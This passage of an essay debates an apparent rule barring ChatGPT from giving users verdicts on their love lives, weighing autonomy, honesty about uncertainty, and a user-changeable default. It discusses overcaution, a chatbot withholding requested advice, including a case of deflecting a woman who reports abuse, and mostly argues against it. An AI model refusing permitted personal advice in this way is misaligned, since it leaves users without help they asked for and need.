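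OpenAI's own reasoning partly supports this objection. In March 2026, the company said it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom". It said it doesn't train its models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That reasoning is hard to reconcile with a rule that forbids users from asking ChatGPT to settle questions about their own love lives.

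The best reply is that a chatbot often has no verdict worth giving. After hearing one partner's side for ten minutes, it doesn't know whether the couple should separate, and saying so is honest, not paternalistic. A lawyer who declines to predict what a jury will do isn't treating her client like a child. But this reply covers only cases in which the chatbot can't tell. If a woman says her boyfriend hits her and asks whether she should leave, telling her that only she can decide would withhold something she needs to hear. The reply will also weaken if chatbots get better at giving personal advice.

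Another reply is that many people, including nearly half of the donors, want to rely on AI less than they do. But about as many were content with their use, and a rule that protects the first group also restricts the second.

A default that users can change would avoid most of the conflict. The chatbot could begin with questions and considerations, then give its opinion to anyone who still wants it and say honestly how unsure it is. This would take users an extra minute or two and make them aware that they were asking for a verdict. But people who are exhausted or in a crisis would probably ask for the opinion every time, and they may be the most likely to follow it.
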